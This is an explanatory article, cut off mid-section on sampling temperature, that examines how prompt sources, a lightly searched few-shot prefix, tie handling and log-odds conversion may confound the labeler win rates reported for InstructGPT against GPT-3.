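# Measurement confounds in labeler win rates between instruction-tuned and base language models

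## What did the InstructGPT study compare, and what does a labeler win rate measure?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, further on example answers and judgments from people. OpenAI announced the models in January 2022 and made them the default on its API, the service through which outside developers use its models. The main evidence for them came from paid contractors, called labelers, who read outputs from InstructGPT and GPT-3 for the same requests and indicated which they preferred. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3. Labelers even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

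Win rates have since become a central measure in research on training models from human preferences. But a win rate depends on the conditions of the comparison as well as on the two models, and this comparison was unusual because it matched a model trained to carry out requests with one trained only to continue text.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. When a user types in a prompt, the model produces text that is likely to come next, which may or may not be an answer.

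*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes InstructGPT, shows how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to the same prompt. The prompt contains a short function that computes a binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose r items out of n) and a question about the purpose of the list C in the code. GPT-3 produced four lettered options, starting with "to store the value of C[0]", as if it were continuing a multiple-choice exam question. InstructGPT produced a two-sentence explanation that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient as the function runs.

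This comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate a behavior, but they did not select among the outputs. They note that GPT-3 answers the question about half the time and that InstructGPT's answer is not quite correct. It describes the function as stepping through values of n and r, which are fixed inputs. The list holds part of one row of Pascal's triangle, which the loop updates on each pass. A labeler who prefers the InstructGPT output here is mostly rewarding it for giving an answer at all.

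Users of a base model can get around this problem by putting worked examples before the request, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls this the few-shot setting, typically with 10 to 100 examples. The one-shot setting has one example, and the zero-shot setting has only an instruction. The model's parameters stay the same in all three. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also compared InstructGPT with "prompted GPT-3", which is GPT-3 with the same few-shot prefix, chosen through a small in-house contest, before every request.

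OpenAI made InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned model, by changing GPT-3's parameters through further training. About 40 labelers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on roughly 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers also ranked sets of four to nine model outputs for some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that labelers would probably prefer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the SFT model so that its answers scored high on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original SFT model. Training against a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

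The whole procedure took little computation compared with GPT-3's original training. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, while the original training used 3,640. OpenAI suggested in its public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. If that is right, the study compared two ways of getting at much the same abilities, and its result depends a good deal on how much effort went into each.

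### How the labelers compared the models

The test set contained 3,196 mostly short prompts, with a median length of 49 tokens. None came from users whose prompts appeared in the training data, so the models could not benefit from having seen other requests by the same users. However, the test prompts came from the same kind of source as the training prompts.

For each prompt, a labeler saw outputs from several models and worked through them in two steps:

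1. The labeler scored each output separately for overall quality, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. Did it fail to follow the instruction? Would it be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant? Did it contain violent content?
2. The labeler then ranked all the outputs for that prompt from best to worst. The instructions encouraged ties where two outputs seemed about equally good.

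The labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted. They used OpenAI's written guidelines on what makes an output good.

Ouyang and colleagues then calculated how often labelers preferred each model's outputs to those of a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose it because it performed near the middle of the models compared. This win rate was lowest for GPT-3, higher for prompted GPT-3, higher still for SFT, and highest for the RLHF models.

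Labelers also compared the largest models directly. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to prompted GPT-3 71 ± 4% of the time. The third headline result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The paper's main chart shows this through the two models' win rates against the common baseline.

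The margins are 95% confidence intervals. They account only for random variation in which comparisons the labelers happened to make. A design flaw that biased every comparison in the same direction would not widen them. About 500 independent comparisons would give margins of this size, so the head-to-head comparisons probably used only part of the test set.

The labelers' answers to yes-or-no questions partly show what they were reacting to. They judged that InstructGPT attempted the right task and followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did. On tasks like summarization, where an answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

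### What a win rate records

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a formal definition. Take a prompt x, an output a from model A and an output b from model B. There is some probability that a judge prefers a to b. The win rate of A over B is the average of that probability over the prompts and over the outputs that the two models produce:

win rate of A over B = E[ P(judge prefers a to b, given x) ]

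The win rate depends on the distribution of prompts, the outputs of A and B, and the labelers who judge them. The 85% figure therefore means roughly that these labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 prompted without examples 85% of the time on requests of this kind.

There is also a bookkeeping choice about ties. The report on a later commercial model, *Command A* (2025), describes a human evaluation of much the same shape, in which annotators scored two outputs from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference. It counts each tie as half a win:

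win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

The alternative is to discard ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did when training their reward model. If A wins 68 of 100 comparisons, B wins 12 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 85% without the ties and 78% with ties counted as half-wins. That share of ties is realistic. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports 20.4% ties among nearly 1.4 million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models.

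Win rates are hard to split into separate effects because the same effect changes a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100. An effect that raises a win rate from 50% to 73% would raise one of 88% only to about 95%. The usual solution is to convert a win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). An even contest then has a value of 0, and both of those increases are about 1. The table converts the win rates that Ouyang and colleagues report for the largest InstructGPT. For comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, which are both collections of public language tasks with instructions attached.

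| Opponent of 175B InstructGPT | Win rate | Log-odds | 95% interval in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 1.73 | 1.52 to 1.99 |
| Prompted GPT-3 | 71 ± 4% | 0.90 | 0.71 to 1.10 |
| SFT baseline | 73.4 ± 2% | 1.02 | 0.91 to 1.12 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 1.27 | 1.05 to 1.52 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 1.32 | 1.10 to 1.59 |

**The Bradley-Terry model.** What makes log-odds so convenient is an assumption that statisticians have long used to rank chess players and sports teams. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one strength score s and supposes that

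log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B)

Differences in strength then add up from one pair to the next. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 77.8% of the time. Chatbot Arena ranks models by these strengths. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a plain average of win rates treats all wins equally and can mislead when some models have faced stronger opponents than others. OpenAI's reward model uses the same formula, with the difference between two answers' rewards representing the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other.

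Applying the model to the headline numbers gives a first estimate of the prefix's effect. The gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is 1.73 without the prefix and 0.90 when GPT-3 has it. The difference of about 0.84 would mean that prompted GPT-3 beats plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time.

The InstructGPT paper's results can be used to check how well win rates against a shared baseline predict the win rate in a direct comparison. Against the SFT baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time and the FLAN model 29.8%. In log-odds, InstructGPT is 1.02 above the baseline and the FLAN model 0.86 below it. The gap of about 1.9 predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% when labelers compared the two directly. For T0, the prediction is 88% and the observed figure 79%. Both predictions are too high by 0.6 to 0.7 in log-odds, which is more than the margins of error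 can easily explain.

One possible cause is careless or arbitrary votes. If some judgments are effectively random, even a much better model can't get near a 100% win rate, and Bradley-Terry doesn't account for this ceiling. Differences in the prompts sampled or in how ties were treated could also contribute. The error is nearly as big as the apparent effect of the prefix, so sums of log-odds from this study can give rough effect sizes but not a precise breakdown.

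Another problem with converting an average win rate is that the average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose GPT-3 misreads half the prompts and doesn't answer them, losing 99% of those comparisons, and answers the other half but loses 71%. Its opponent's overall win rate is 85%, the same as that of a model that wins 85% of comparisons on every kind of prompt. These numbers are invented, but GPT-3 answers the list C question about half the time, so the possibility deserves attention.

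A win rate measures how often labelers prefer one model's answers, but not how strongly they prefer them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to measure this strength by asking labelers how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse. They collected over 25,000 such judgments. A win rate would count two of their pairs equally, although one had a high value (6.34) and the other a low value (0.13). In the high-value pair, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the preferred answer was a proper explanation. In the low-value pair, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably, and the preferred one was more formal and informative.

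Log-odds do not fix this problem. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are the same, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. High log-odds mean that judges reliably pick the winner, not that the difference matters much. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method using only better-or-worse judgments can always find the model that people would prefer overall.

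Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. A win rate, or a close relative of it, is therefore the right summary of which answers people chose, but those choices give incomplete information about how good the answers were.

The loss may be modest when the aim is only to rank models. Annotators in the *Command A* evaluation could mark an output as "much better" or "slightly better", and using this finer scale did not change the ranking. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the 1-to-7 scores in the InstructGPT study largely tracked the preferences. But a seven-point scale has no fixed unit, so a rise from 2 to 4 may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 4 to 6, and neither the scores nor the win rate can show that one model is "twice as helpful" as another.

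### Two questions, and the word "confound"

The labelers almost certainly did prefer InstructGPT's outputs. An 85% win rate is far above what chance would produce, and a separate group of labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

It is much harder to determine why the labelers preferred those outputs, and most of the conclusions people want to draw from the study depend on the reason. OpenAI presented the result as evidence that training on human feedback makes a model more helpful to its users. The win rate measures that only if the labelers' preferences were due entirely or mostly to differences in helpfulness. A confound is a difference between the compared conditions that affects the result but is not the quality the study is meant to measure. For example, if labelers tend to favor longer answers and one model writes longer answers,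 that model will win some comparisons for reasons unrelated to how useful its answers are.

Whether something counts as a confound depends on the claim. GPT-3's list of exam options was useless to the person who asked about the code. If the claim is that InstructGPT serves people better when they type in a question without examples, GPT-3's failure to answer is something the study should measure, and the labelers were right to penalize it. If the claim is that human feedback gave the model abilities or judgment that GPT-3 lacked, the same failure is a confound, because putting a few examples before the question might have fixed it.

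The win rate has four suspected confounds. The test prompts came from people who were already using an instruction-tuned model. The comparison used a single prefix to represent everything that prompting might have done for GPT-3. The labelers came from the team whose answers and rankings had trained the winning model. They may also have favored long, neatly formatted answers with a helpful tone, regardless of content.

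## Did the test prompts favor the tuned models?

The prompts in the main test set all came from people using an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had deployed in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing text and seeing how a model responds. They could ask it for things directly, and usually did so. Ouyang and colleagues later gave the same prompts to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text.

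### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI asked labelers to write instructions for training the first InstructGPT because customers rarely sent any to the ordinary GPT-3 models. The labelers invented some tasks, wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples, and based the rest on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a model on the labelers' answers, released it, and collected the prompts people sent it. Customers' prompts made up about 80% of the training prompts for the final reward model, all the prompts for reinforcement learning, and the whole test set.

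This process could favor InstructGPT even if nobody at OpenAI intended it to. People reword a prompt when it fails and keep the wordings that work. Customers of an instruction-tuned model therefore had reason to settle on short, direct requests, while GPT-3 customers had reason to write the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the text they wanted.

OpenAI kept training and test customers separate, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept no more than about 200 prompts from any one organization. The test set averages 1.81 prompts per customer, so it covers roughly 1,770 customers. These sampling steps keep a few heavy users from dominating the results, but they don't address the suspected bias, because customers in both sets were writing for the same early InstructGPT.

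The sample also leaves out prompts from the finished products that customers had built on the API. OpenAI used only Playground prompts because it could get consent more easily there, through an alert that appeared whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model. For most of the project, OpenAI chose the API's users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the eventual group toward the company's networks.

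### How the two kinds of prompts differ

Ouyang and colleagues print a table of fictional but realistic examples of the prompts that customers sent to InstructGPT and to GPT-3, and pair some of the examples by task.

| Task | InstructGPT prompt | GPT-3 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" | "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." |
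| Summarization | "Summarize this for a second-grade student:", then the text | A remark that a second grader asked about a passage, the passage, and a lead-in to the plain version that the writer gave him |
| Rewriting | "Rewrite the following text to be more light-hearted:", then the text | A nonstandard English sentence with its standard version, then another sentence with the standard version missing |
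| Generation | "Write a creative ad for the following product", then a description | "The name of the next Star Wars movie is" |

The two summarization prompts are meant to produce the same output. The InstructGPT customer asks for it directly, while the GPT-3 customer writes a short story in which someone has already explained the passage to a child, and ends the prompt just before the explanation so that the model will write it.

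The two sets overlap. Both contain the same introduction to a conversation with a friendly AI assistant, and the GPT-3 set includes a few plain requests, such as "Name some rare gems". By a rough count, about a quarter of the 36 InstructGPT examples rely on the model to continue a text or pattern instead of making a request, compared with about two-thirds of the 26 GPT-3 examples. OpenAI's researchers made these examples up to show a range of uses, so the shares in real traffic could be quite different.

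In data from real traffic, labelers marked 15.5% of the prompts in the reward model's training set and 16.2% of those in its validation set as "continuation style". Ouyang and colleagues give no figure for the test set, but it came from much the same source, so about one in six is a reasonable guess. The length of the test prompts also suggests that most were bare requests, since a quarter had 17 tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for worked examples.

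The labelers also sorted the reward model's prompts by what the customer wanted. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story or an ad, accounted for 45.6%. The other categories were answering questions from general knowledge (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%), chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%), summarization (4.2%), classification (3.5%), answering questions about a supplied text (2.6%) and extracting information from a text (1.9%). The remaining 3.5% fell outside these categories. So most of the comparisons concerned writing that has no single right answer.

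### OpenAI's check on GPT-3 prompts

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts likely "disadvantage the GPT-3 baselines", because customers wrote them for InstructGPT models. They therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, using both labelers who had supplied training data and a separate group who had not. The results did "not change significantly", although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

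In the main text of the shorter NeurIPS 2022 version, Ouyang and colleagues leave out both the admission and the sentence reporting the result of the check, so readers could easily miss them. They describe the source of the prompts only as "a commercial language model API", without mentioning that customers had been writing for an earlier InstructGPT. Page limits and anonymous review may well explain the changes, but the caveat matters to anyone interpreting the 85%.

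The check is the most direct evidence on whether the prompts' origin decided the result, and it counts against that idea. If GPT-3 had lost mainly because the other model's customers wrote the prompts, it should have done much better on prompts from its own customers, but it didn't.

It is harder to say how much better InstructGPT could have done without anyone noticing. The results appear only in a chart, as win rates against the SFT baseline, and there is no direct comparison of InstructGPT and GPT-3 on GPT-3 prompts. A change can also be fairly large without being statistically significant. If each win rate had a margin of error of 4 points, as in the comparison with prompted GPT-3, two win rates would have to differ by nearly 6 points for the difference to be significant. A fall from 85% to 79%, or 0.4 in log-odds, could escape notice.

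The check also omitted prompted GPT-3, the version with a few-shot prefix. Ouyang and colleagues reason that GPT-3 prompts are already designed to work well with GPT-3. That makes sense for a prompt with its own worked examples, where an unrelated prefix might only confuse the model. It is less convincing for "Name some rare gems", where a prefix might have helped as much as it did on InstructGPT prompts. OpenAI's announcement says that labelers preferred InstructGPT on both kinds of prompts and that this "holds true" when GPT-3 is given a prefix, but the paper supports the second claim only for InstructGPT prompts.

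Labelers also had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted. The guidelines covered continuations, so a labeler given the opening of a story about a frog named Julius could assume that the task was to continue it. But one of the GPT-3 examples is just the line "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times. Its writer may have wanted a fifth copy, a different sentence about the game, or just to see what would happen. Labelers could skip prompts when the task was very unclear, which would tend to remove the GPT-3 prompts that looked least like instructions. Even in the main test set, they marked the intent of 7.9% of prompts as unclear.

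### Tasks on which GPT-3 did better

The InstructGPT paper contains one other set of human comparisons, on prompts that call for continuation. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether models produce offensive text. One example is "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so". Labelers judged continuations of 1,729 of these openings by the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, SFT and InstructGPT. They rated how toxic each continuation was and how naturally it followed from the opening, then ranked the three.

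Ouyang and colleagues report that the SFT model was the least toxic of the three but also wrote the least natural continuations and ranked last. It lost to GPT-3 on these prompts, although it had comfortably beaten GPT-3 on the main test set with the same training and the same kind of judges. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model's outputs were very short or degenerate.

InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 on these openings appears only as bars in a chart. The chart's scale has a mark every 20 points and stops at 60%, so the win rate must have been lower than the 85% on the main test set. The rankings also depended on toxicity. OpenAI chose the openings to include many toxic ones, and labelers had to rank outputs by how well they continued the sentence in a "respectful, plausible, and non-toxic manner". When all the outputs were plausible, OpenAI told them to put low toxicity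 first. That should have helped the SFT model, so its last place is stronger evidence that it was worse at continuing text.

GPT-3 also outscored InstructGPT on several automatically scored public benchmarks. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The first two rows show the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, the third shows BLEU, a standard translation score, and the last two show the percentage of correct choices.

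| Benchmark | GPT-3, no examples | InstructGPT, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | InstructGPT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
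| RTE (judging whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 56.3 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

OpenAI calls such losses an "alignment tax". They were mostly larger in a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which scored 43.7 on SQuADv2 and 24.2 on translation without examples. For the final InstructGPT, OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning to reduce these losses.

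The benchmarks are no more neutral than the customers' requests. Their prompts end with a cue such as "Answer:" or "English:", which shows a base model what kind of text comes next. The scoring also penalizes a correct answer in a full sentence when the reference answer is two words long. On DROP, GPT-3's lead over InstructGPT shrinks from 12.3 points to 1.9 when the prompt includes four worked passages. This suggests that much of the original gap arose because InstructGPT lacked information about the form of answer the test required, the same problem GPT-3 had with customers' requests.

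These losses would barely affect the results on the main test set. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of the reward model's prompts, and translation was only part of the 6.6% that labelers classed as rewriting.

A mismatch between training and test can hurt an instruction-tuned model too. OpenAI tuned copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, which taught them to follow instructions, but mostly for academic tasks with short, easily checked answers. OpenAI trained each copy on about 900,000 examples, compared with about 13,000 prompts for the SFT model, but labelers rated the copies only about as highly as prompted GPT-3. Labelers preferred the SFT model to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues describe these two models as "slightly worse" than SFT, but SFT's margin over them is about the same as InstructGPT's over prompted GPT-3.

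The comparison with SFT is especially useful because none of the three models went through reinforcement learning, so they differed mainly in their training data. That difference accounted for 0.9 to 1.0 in log-odds. Part of it must reflect the form and quality of the example answers, since a model learns something different from a labeler's careful paragraph than from a one-word label. The rest reflects how closely the training tasks resembled the test.

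Ouyang and colleagues conclude that public datasets do not represent what customers do with language models. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. These figures also support a less flattering interpretation, that the test prompts favored OpenAI's models, and the two can both be true. Measuring the size of that advantage would also require human comparisons on the kinds of tasks found in FLAN and T0, and the paper has none.

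Later comparisons have also found tasks that favor base models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested random number generation, games such as rock-paper-scissors, where predictable players lose, and creative writing. Base models consistently did better than versions tuned to be helpful and safe. The tuned models produced the number 7 too often, became almost fully predictable in some game states, and favored pleasant writing over original writing. A labeler who sees one answer at a time could hardly detect the first two faults, because each answer can be acceptable on its own.

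*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares how well models reproduce the range of styles in human writing, and a base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), base models beat their tuned versions in most categories of MedCalc, a set of medical calculation problems, when the prompt contained no worked examples. The tuned models needed eight examples to reach comparable accuracy, a reversal of the usual pattern. However, a problem counted as solved if any of a model's 20 attempts succeeded, which rewards a model whose answers vary. A user who reads only the first answer might prefer the tuned model.

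Not every unusual task favors base models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every model family, the tuned model did at least as well as its base version, though all the models did poorly. These results come from newer models and are mostly automatic scores, so they can't be used to correct the 2022 win rate, but they do confirm that the choice of task can decide which kind of model wins.

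### How far a different mix would move the win rate

A simple formula gives the effect of the mix. Let c be the share of continuation-style prompts in a test set. Then

overall win rate = (1 − c) × (win rate on instructions) + c × (win rate on continuations)

Suppose a tuned model wins 85% of comparisons on instructions and 60% on continuations. If 15.5% of the prompts are continuations, as in the reward model's training set, its overall win rate is 81%. If 84.5% are continuations, its overall win rate is 64%. The models and judges are the same in both cases, but the second result is lower by about 0.9 in log-odds, roughly the apparent effect of giving GPT-3 its few-shot prefix.

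Changing the mix of prompts could make GPT-3 the overall winner only if it won on some kind of prompt, because an average lies between the numbers that go into it. A tuned model can lose on one kind of prompt, as the SFT model lost to GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts. But there is no comparable evidence that InstructGPT lost on any large group of customers' prompts.

OpenAI's check on GPT-3 prompts also suggests that InstructGPT won more than 60% of continuations. The observed 85% win rate was an average over continuations and instructions. If 15.5% of the prompts were continuations and InstructGPT won only 60% of those, it must have won about 90% of the instructions. Its overall win rate would then fall to 70% on a test set with two-thirds continuations, roughly their share among the GPT-3 examples. A 15-point drop should have been obvious in the check, but Ouyang and colleagues saw no significant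 change.

A smaller difference would fit the evidence better. Win rates of 87% on instructions and 75% on continuations would produce 85% on the main test set and 79% on GPT-3 prompts, a drop the check could have missed. So the source of the prompts may account for as much as 0.4 of the 1.73 log-odds between InstructGPT and GPT-3, and quite possibly much less. This estimate assumes that the check was about as precise as the headline comparisons and that labelers understood what GPT-3's customers wanted. If they often misunderstood, the effect could be larger.

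### The case for testing on customers' requests

OpenAI was choosing a default model for its API, so its customers' own requests are an obvious test. People find it natural to ask for what they want. Having to disguise a request as an unfinished document is a real burden, and a model that removes it is more helpful in the ordinary sense of the word. Ouyang and colleagues limit one of their broadest claims to this setting, arguing that aligning existing models is currently a better investment than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

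Prompts sent to GPT-3 aren't neutral either. Customers had presumably stopped sending many of the requests it handled badly, so the remaining prompts would favor its strengths. Neither set shows what people would want from a language model if they hadn't already adapted to a particular one.

The argument from customers' needs is weaker for software built on the API. A developer may spend an hour finding the right wording for GPT-3 and then have a program reuse the prompt thousands of times, so the effort per use is small. OpenAI excluded this kind of traffic from the test set, so the 85% applies best to a person typing a fresh request, which was only one of the ways people used these models in 2021.

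A better test of what the models can do would keep the user's need the same and word the prompt to suit each model. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, giving instruction-tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. Other researchers have left base models out. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) evaluated instruction-tuned models on 805 requests but excluded the untuned LLaMA models because they had "little instruction-following ability without further prompt engineering".

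The InstructGPT study came closest to a matched test when it compared its models with prompted GPT-3, but it used the same prefix for every task, from writing short stories to listing place names.

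## Was GPT-3 prompted as well as it could have been?

The prefix came from a contest between two of the InstructGPT paper's authors, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida. Each spent an hour trying out ideas on GPT-3 and submitted two prefixes. OpenAI ran GPT-3 with each of the four on prompts from its validation set, scored the outputs with the reward model, and kept the prefix with the highest score, which was one of Almeida's.

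Ouyang and colleagues mention the prefix contest only in a footnote, but InstructGPT's 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3 depends on its result. With a weak prefix, GPT-3 would have made avoidable mistakes, and the labelers would have counted those mistakes in InstructGPT's favor.

### How hard OpenAI searched

The search for a GPT-3 prompt, with two hours and four candidates, was light compared with the rest of the project. For the largest SFT model, OpenAI tried five learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and several lengths of training. It chose the final RLHF models partly by labelers' scores for their outputs.

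Trying more candidates would probably have produced a better prefix. If the quality of the prefixes a researcher can write in half an hour follows a bell curve, the best of four will average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Errors in the reward model's scoring would shrink both gains.

The wording of a prompt affected how well GPT-3 performed. Perez, Kiela and Cho, in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested GPT-3 and smaller models on 41 kinds of factual question, such as a person's birthplace, with an average of 12 wordings for each kind. They gave the models five worked examples and tried to pick the best wording using only those five. The wordings they picked were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate on average than the best ones. With the largest GPT-3, the method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9%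 for a random choice.

Perez and colleagues concluded that published results overstate what a model can do with only a few examples, because researchers usually choose their prompts by testing them on many extra ones. This is the opposite of the complaint about a light search. Prompted GPT-3 had similar help, since the reward model that judged the prefix contest was trained on labelers' rankings, and OpenAI was therefore choosing the prefix by a prediction of what labelers would prefer.

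The reward model helped the other models more than it helped GPT-3. OpenAI used its scores to choose the final SFT model and the best versions of the FLAN and T0 models. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on the reward model's scores for 256,000 outputs, whereas for GPT-3 it used the scores only to choose one of four prefixes. This favored GPT-3 compared with picking a prefix blindly, but it can't have given GPT-3 an advantage over InstructGPT.

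### How much the prefix helped

The prefix cut InstructGPT's lead in log-odds from 1.73 to 0.90, a reduction of 48%. If the two comparisons are independent, their margins of error imply a reduction of between about 35% and 62%.

Careless voting would not change the prefix's share of the lead much. If a tenth of the labelers' votes were coin tosses, the win rates among the other votes would be 89% without the prefix and 73% with it, or 2.08 and 1.01 in log-odds. The prefix would still account for about half of the lead in log-odds.

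It is harder to say what the other half consists of. Suppose again that plain GPT-3 leaves half the prompts unanswered and loses 71% of the comparisons on the rest, which fits InstructGPT's overall win rate of 85%. If a prefix gets GPT-3 to answer every prompt, InstructGPT's win rate drops to 71%, which matches the labelers' judgments. In that case the prefix removed the whole effect of unanswered prompts, and the remaining 0.90 reflects the difference in answer quality.

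But the win rate would also be 71% if prompted GPT-3 still failed to give a real answer on a fifth of the prompts and lost only 64% of the others. The lead among real answers would then be 0.58 in log-odds, and a better prefix could have removed the rest of the measured lead. If GPT-3 failed on a tenth of the prompts, the lead among real answers would be 0.75.

On one benchmark in the InstructGPT paper, GPT-3 did much worse than InstructGPT even with worked examples in its prompt. The benchmark, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI put six question-and-answer pairs before each question, which made clear that GPT-3 should answer it. Models trained to grade the answers rated 25% of GPT-3's as both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's. TruthfulQA's creators had selected some questions because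 GPT-3 got them wrong, but Ouyang and colleagues report nearly as large an improvement on the rest.

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 fell from 44 points to 7 when OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. GPT-3's score stayed at 24%, while InstructGPT's fell to 32% because it followed the instruction and often declined to answer. Any comparison that uses a single prompt, including the one with prompted GPT-3, could change this much under a different prompt.

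### Running on past the answer

OpenAI published outputs for five labeler-written prompts, picked from 15 to show a range of tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-3 no prefix for these prompts, and GPT-3's outputs show what a prefix has to correct.

- Given a definition of "serendipity" and asked to use the word in a sentence, GPT-3 wrote three more exercises of the same kind.
- Asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, it wrote the next step of the recipe. InstructGPT wrote the same step and then gave a list.
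- Asked to pick out one good and one bad trend in a news story about unemployment, it continued the story.
- Asked what causes the "anxiety lump" people feel under stress, it began an answer that turned into a long self-help article with headings.
- Given an article about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death and three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers and stopped. One was wrong.

The last prompt was already formatted like a test paper, so an answer was the likely continuation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) describes the same behaviors in newer base models. They repeat the question, generate more questions, add background, or answer in a way people don't like.

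Worked examples in a prompt control how a base model starts its answer more reliably than where it stops. In a document of questions and answers, another question usually follows each answer, so a base model that has picked up the pattern will go on to write the next question. Developers deal with this by putting a marker between the examples and cutting off the output when the model produces that marker.

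OpenAI used a rule of this kind on the public benchmarks, where it cut every output at the first line break. The same rule would cut off a letter or a story after its first line, so customers' requests needed a different one. The guidelines told labelers to mark down "overly long or rambling answers", so if labelers saw prompted GPT-3's outputs with invented questions still attached, part of the 71% win rate reflects extra text that a line of code could have removed.

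The problem was well known at the time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had people compare versions of Anthropic's chat assistant, but left out unprompted base models because they would rarely keep to the dialogue format or signal the end of a reply.

Better examples in the prompt do not always stop a base model from producing unusable outputs. In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) counted outputs that were plainly unusable because they ran on to a limit of 2,048 tokens or contained unrequested code. Llama 3.2 1B, a base model with a billion parameters, made these errors on about 24% of requests when given only a bare template marking where the question ended and the answer should begin, and on 13% when given a carefully written prompt. Larger models did better, and GPT-3 was far larger,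 but it was also older and trained on less text.

### Sampling settings

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature makes this choice more or less adventurous. At temperature T, a token whose original probability was p gets the new probability

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

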